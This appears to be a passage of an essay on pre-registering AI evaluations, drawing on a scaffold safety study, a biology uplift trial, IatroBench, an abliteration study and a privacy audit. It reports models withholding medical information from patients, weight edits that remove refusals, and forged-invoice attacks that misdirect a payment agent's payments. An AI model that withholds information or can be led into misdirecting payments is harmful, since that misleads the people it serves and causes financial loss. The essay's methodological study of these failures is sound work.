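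The registration showed which of the two scoring methods Gringras had preferred before seeing any results, although it didn't prevent the mistake. The registration also doesn't prove that the judge was right. A second judge, Opus 4.6, agreed with the first on 95% of the responses that could be compared, but two language models can share a bias.

### Nine entries in a log

Gringras's log of departures from the plan has nine entries, four of them marked as resolved because the final study followed the plan after all. The others include a sixth model, which Gringras added before seeing the results, and a change to the main statistical model. The plan called for a mixed model that gave each question its own difficulty, but Gringras used a logistic regression that allows for correlation between results on the same question. The diagnostics for the original model are no longer available.

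One registered benchmark had a more basic problem. Its questions were meant to test sycophancy but turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular kind of internal mechanism. Gringras added real sycophancy questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a separate control, with 12,000 responses. Following the original plan exactly would have produced a precise measurement of something other than sycophancy. But because of the replacement, a quarter of the study's benchmarks weren't in the original registration.

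Another entry records a configuration error that capped all responses at 1,024 tokens. The plan had set that limit only for direct responses and allowed 2,048 tokens for scaffolded ones. The error could make scaffolds look worse, because the scoring program may be unable to read an answer that was cut short, and unreadable answers count as unsafe. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini's score under ReAct fell by 1.6 points when unreadable answers were counted as unsafe, but rose by 0.6 points when they were excluded. The 2.2-point difference is larger than the equivalence margin.

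Such details could therefore change the conclusion about a difference of 0.8 points, but they matter much less for map-reduce. Gringras repeated the analysis in 18 ways, leaving out different benchmarks and models and treating unreadable answers differently, and map-reduce lowered safety significantly every time.

### A registered outcome with nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models. The registered primary outcome was completing a sequence of three core tasks.

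Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, which would have given the trial 90% power. Instead, five of 76 people succeeded with the internet alone (6.6%) and four of 77 with AI (5.2%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

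With only nine successes in total, the trial was unlikely to detect an effect. By the coin-toss calculation for two groups of about equal size, the AI group would have needed at least eight of the nine successes for a significant result. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, given the internet group's success rate.

The researchers changed the plan several times. On the second day they relaxed the pipetting standard that participants had to meet before moving on to later tasks, because few were meeting it. They also lowered two other thresholds to a fifth of their original level, because the kits and materials they had supplied made the originals unrealistic. The registered test relied on the normal approximation, so they replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. They made these changes before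 they knew which participants were in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favour one group. The changes didn't produce a positive result, since the AI group still had fewer successes.

The registration had more influence on what Hong and colleagues could claim. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, a core task, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (p = 0.025). The AI group also had higher completion at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A team with no registered outcome could have led with either result. Hong and colleagues reported the null primary result first and described the rest as modest or exploratory evidence of a benefit. That order is right, but the primary result is not grounds for reassurance about misuse.

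A pilot study doesn't easily solve this problem. If none of 20 pilot participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Testers of AI systems can do better by registering a number of failures instead of a number of attempts. Suppose they attack the old and new versions of the payment agent equally often and stop at 60 failures in total. If at most 23 come from the new version, they conclude that it is safer. The risk of a false positive is just under 5%, and the power to detect a halved failure rate is just over 80%, however rare the failures are. The drawback is that they can't know in advance how many attempts they will need. They would need about 4,000 on each version if the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, and ten times as many if both rates are ten times lower.

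### When researchers depart from the plan

Other registered AI studies from 2026 departed from their plans in ways that range from small corrections to never running the main analysis.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models withhold useful medical information from patients that they give to doctors. The registration excluded pilot data from the main analysis, but 540 of the 785 scores behind the main results came from a pilot. Gringras lists the departures from the registration in an appendix and, for several results, gives the registered analysis beside the one actually used. Readers can therefore see that one result reverses depending on how empty responses are treated. GPT-5.2 often returned nothing when the question came from a doctor. Counting those blanks as severe omissions makes the model appear to withhold more from doctors, but under the registered rule, which excludes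 them, it withholds more from patients, like the other five models.

However, registration can't correct a biased grader. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses for the main analysis, including its own, and found a gap between patients and doctors of 0.65 points for Opus on a scale from 0 to 4. An independent grader found a gap of 0.06. With the independent grader, the average gap across five models was still significant, but it fell from 0.38 to 0.22, and most of it came from Llama 4.

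Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, studied models with weights edited to stop them refusing requests. The study used 21,600 forecasts of whether a share price would rise or fall. Of the three registered predictions, only the prediction that the edited models would be more optimistic held, with a difference of 12.2 points in one model family and 7.4 in the other. Another prediction concerned forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.45 or less, but at most 0.2% fell in that range so, as in the biology trial, the registered outcome was too rare to be informative. Fafuła then tried a threshold of 0.60 and found the opposite of the predicted effect in one family, but labelled that result exploratory. The third prediction depended on a list of words that express doubt, which the plan required Fafuła to fix before the run. Fafuła fixed it only afterwards and therefore reported that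 result as exploratory too.

The largest departure was in a privacy audit by Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification*, which asked whether questions containing cultural stereotypes make an AI system reveal more personal information from its documents. They registered the leak rate after a particular safety filter as their main measure but never measured it. Instead, they measured leaks before filtering, and they used a different filter and a different form of question. They list eight deviations and state that the paper has no confirmatory result.

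That label turned out to be justified. One of the four cultural groups showed a significant difference of 10 points, opposite to the prediction. But most of the supposed name leaks in that group were just names repeated from the question. When Li and colleagues left names out, no difference was significant after correction. When they reran the comparison questions with more varied wording, the 10-point difference disappeared.

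The table compares the registered analysis with the substitute in four cases.

| Question | Registered analysis | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Does GPT-5.2 omit more for patients than for doctors? (*IatroBench*) | Yes, by 0.41 points | No, it omits more for doctors, by 0.52 points |
| How many of six models clearly omit important information? (*IatroBench*) | Five | Six |
| Is the edited Gemma model less often unsure? (Fafuła) | No difference | No, it is unsure more often (30% against 16%) |
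| Do stereotypes increase leaks after filtering? (Li and colleagues) | Not run | No increase detected before filtering |

Intending to register a study gives readers much less assurance than registering it. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) audited how well language models recommend flats to renters. Lo described the first draft, from 23 August, as "written to be lodged as a pre-registration prior to data collection". Two weeks later, Lo released a new version with results from 9,945 model calls and a list of parts of the design that weren't carried out, including a simpler search program for comparison and variations in the prompt. But unless an independent party holds a dated copy of the draft, readers have to trust Lo about which choices came before the data.

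### Private rehearsals and outside custody

The main objection to registering AI studies is that researchers can run them in private first. This objection is much weaker in medicine. Hong and colleagues could hardly have run their eight-week trial twice to see which outcome worked, but Lo's whole audit cost $57 in model fees, so a private first run would have been affordable.

If an outside body writes the prompts after the registration date, the developer loses most of the benefit of rehearsing. The outside body should also control access to the test and record every run, including abandoned ones. Otherwise the developer could submit ten versions of a system and publish only the one that passed.

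Keeping the prompts secret is harder when the system runs on the developer's own servers, because the prompts will be in the developer's logs after the first test. The outside body then has to write a new set for every test or run the system where the developer can't read the traffic. It should also publish a used set so others can judge whether the prompts were a fair sample of the attacks the company expects.

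Registering a plan to use new questions doesn't ensure that a study will use them. In a second registration, Gringras planned to follow up the scaffold study with questions that didn't overlap with the first set. But all 600 follow-up questions came from the first set, and Gringras didn't run the registered tests, so the paper presents the follow-up's 14,400 evaluations as purely descriptive. An outside body that released only new questions would have caught the overlap before Gringras collected any data.

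### Models that change and plans that are vague

Another objection is that models change faster than researchers can publish. The biology trial and the scaffold study both used models that are now out of date. The trial's models were from mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. The scaffold study's models were from February 2026, and the current version of the paper is from October.

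This is a problem for any slow evaluation, and registration needn't add much to the delay, because filling in a registry's form takes only hours. Researchers can also register a procedure once and apply it to each new model, with a dated entry for every run. Or they can define what they are testing more broadly, as Hong and colleagues did by giving participants access to the leading models from three companies. When two new models came out during the trial, participants could use them without a change of plan. The result describes access to a changing set of models and can't be attributed to any one of them.

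Vague plans are a more serious weakness because they look like a safeguard but don't provide one. *IatroBench* registered two standards for one hypothesis, about whether models are suitably cautious when caution is correct. The average omission score was supposed to be at most 1, and the upper bound of its confidence interval at most 1.5. The average was 1.15 and the upper bound was 1.37, so the models missed the first standard and met the second. Gringras reports both results and classes the hypothesis as supported.

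Another of its hypotheses was precise but almost untestable. Gringras ranked the models by amount of safety training and predicted that those with more would show a larger gap between patients and doctors. With five models, the result could be significant only if their gaps followed the predicted order exactly or with one neighbouring pair swapped. The correlation was 0.10, which is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

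Researchers can find such flaws by writing the analysis program before they register and running it on invented results. An invented average of 1.2 would have revealed the conflict between the two standards. The program for Fafuła's study would have stopped with an error because the word list didn't exist. The plan isn't ready if an outsider runs the program and can't tell whether the hypothesis passed.

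### Finding failures that nobody predicted

Critics also point out that researchers may not think to register the most important failures. For example, no plan would have included a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Even in a registered study, the most useful finding can come from exploration. Gringras noticed that the map-reduce scaffold removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before the model worked on the parts. In a follow-up on two of the benchmarks, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost score for four models and none for a fifth. Much of the apparent loss of safety may therefore have come from how the scaffold presented the questions.

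To turn such a discovery into a firm claim, researchers need a second registration and new data.

Suppose testers explore the payment agent's weaknesses and find that it fails in four of 50 attacks with forged invoices. The observed rate is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 19%. This rate is probably too high, because the testers noticed the category only after it had produced several failures. They could plan for a true rate of 4% and register a test of 200 new attacks with forged invoices, none of them based on the original 50. If at least six succeed, they would conclude that the failure rate for such attacks is above 1%. The test has a 1.6% risk of a false positive if the true rate is exactly 1%, and 81% power if it is 4%.

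The company should start checking invoices by hand before it has the result of the second test, because four misdirected payments are enough reason to act. The test can then show how large the problem is.
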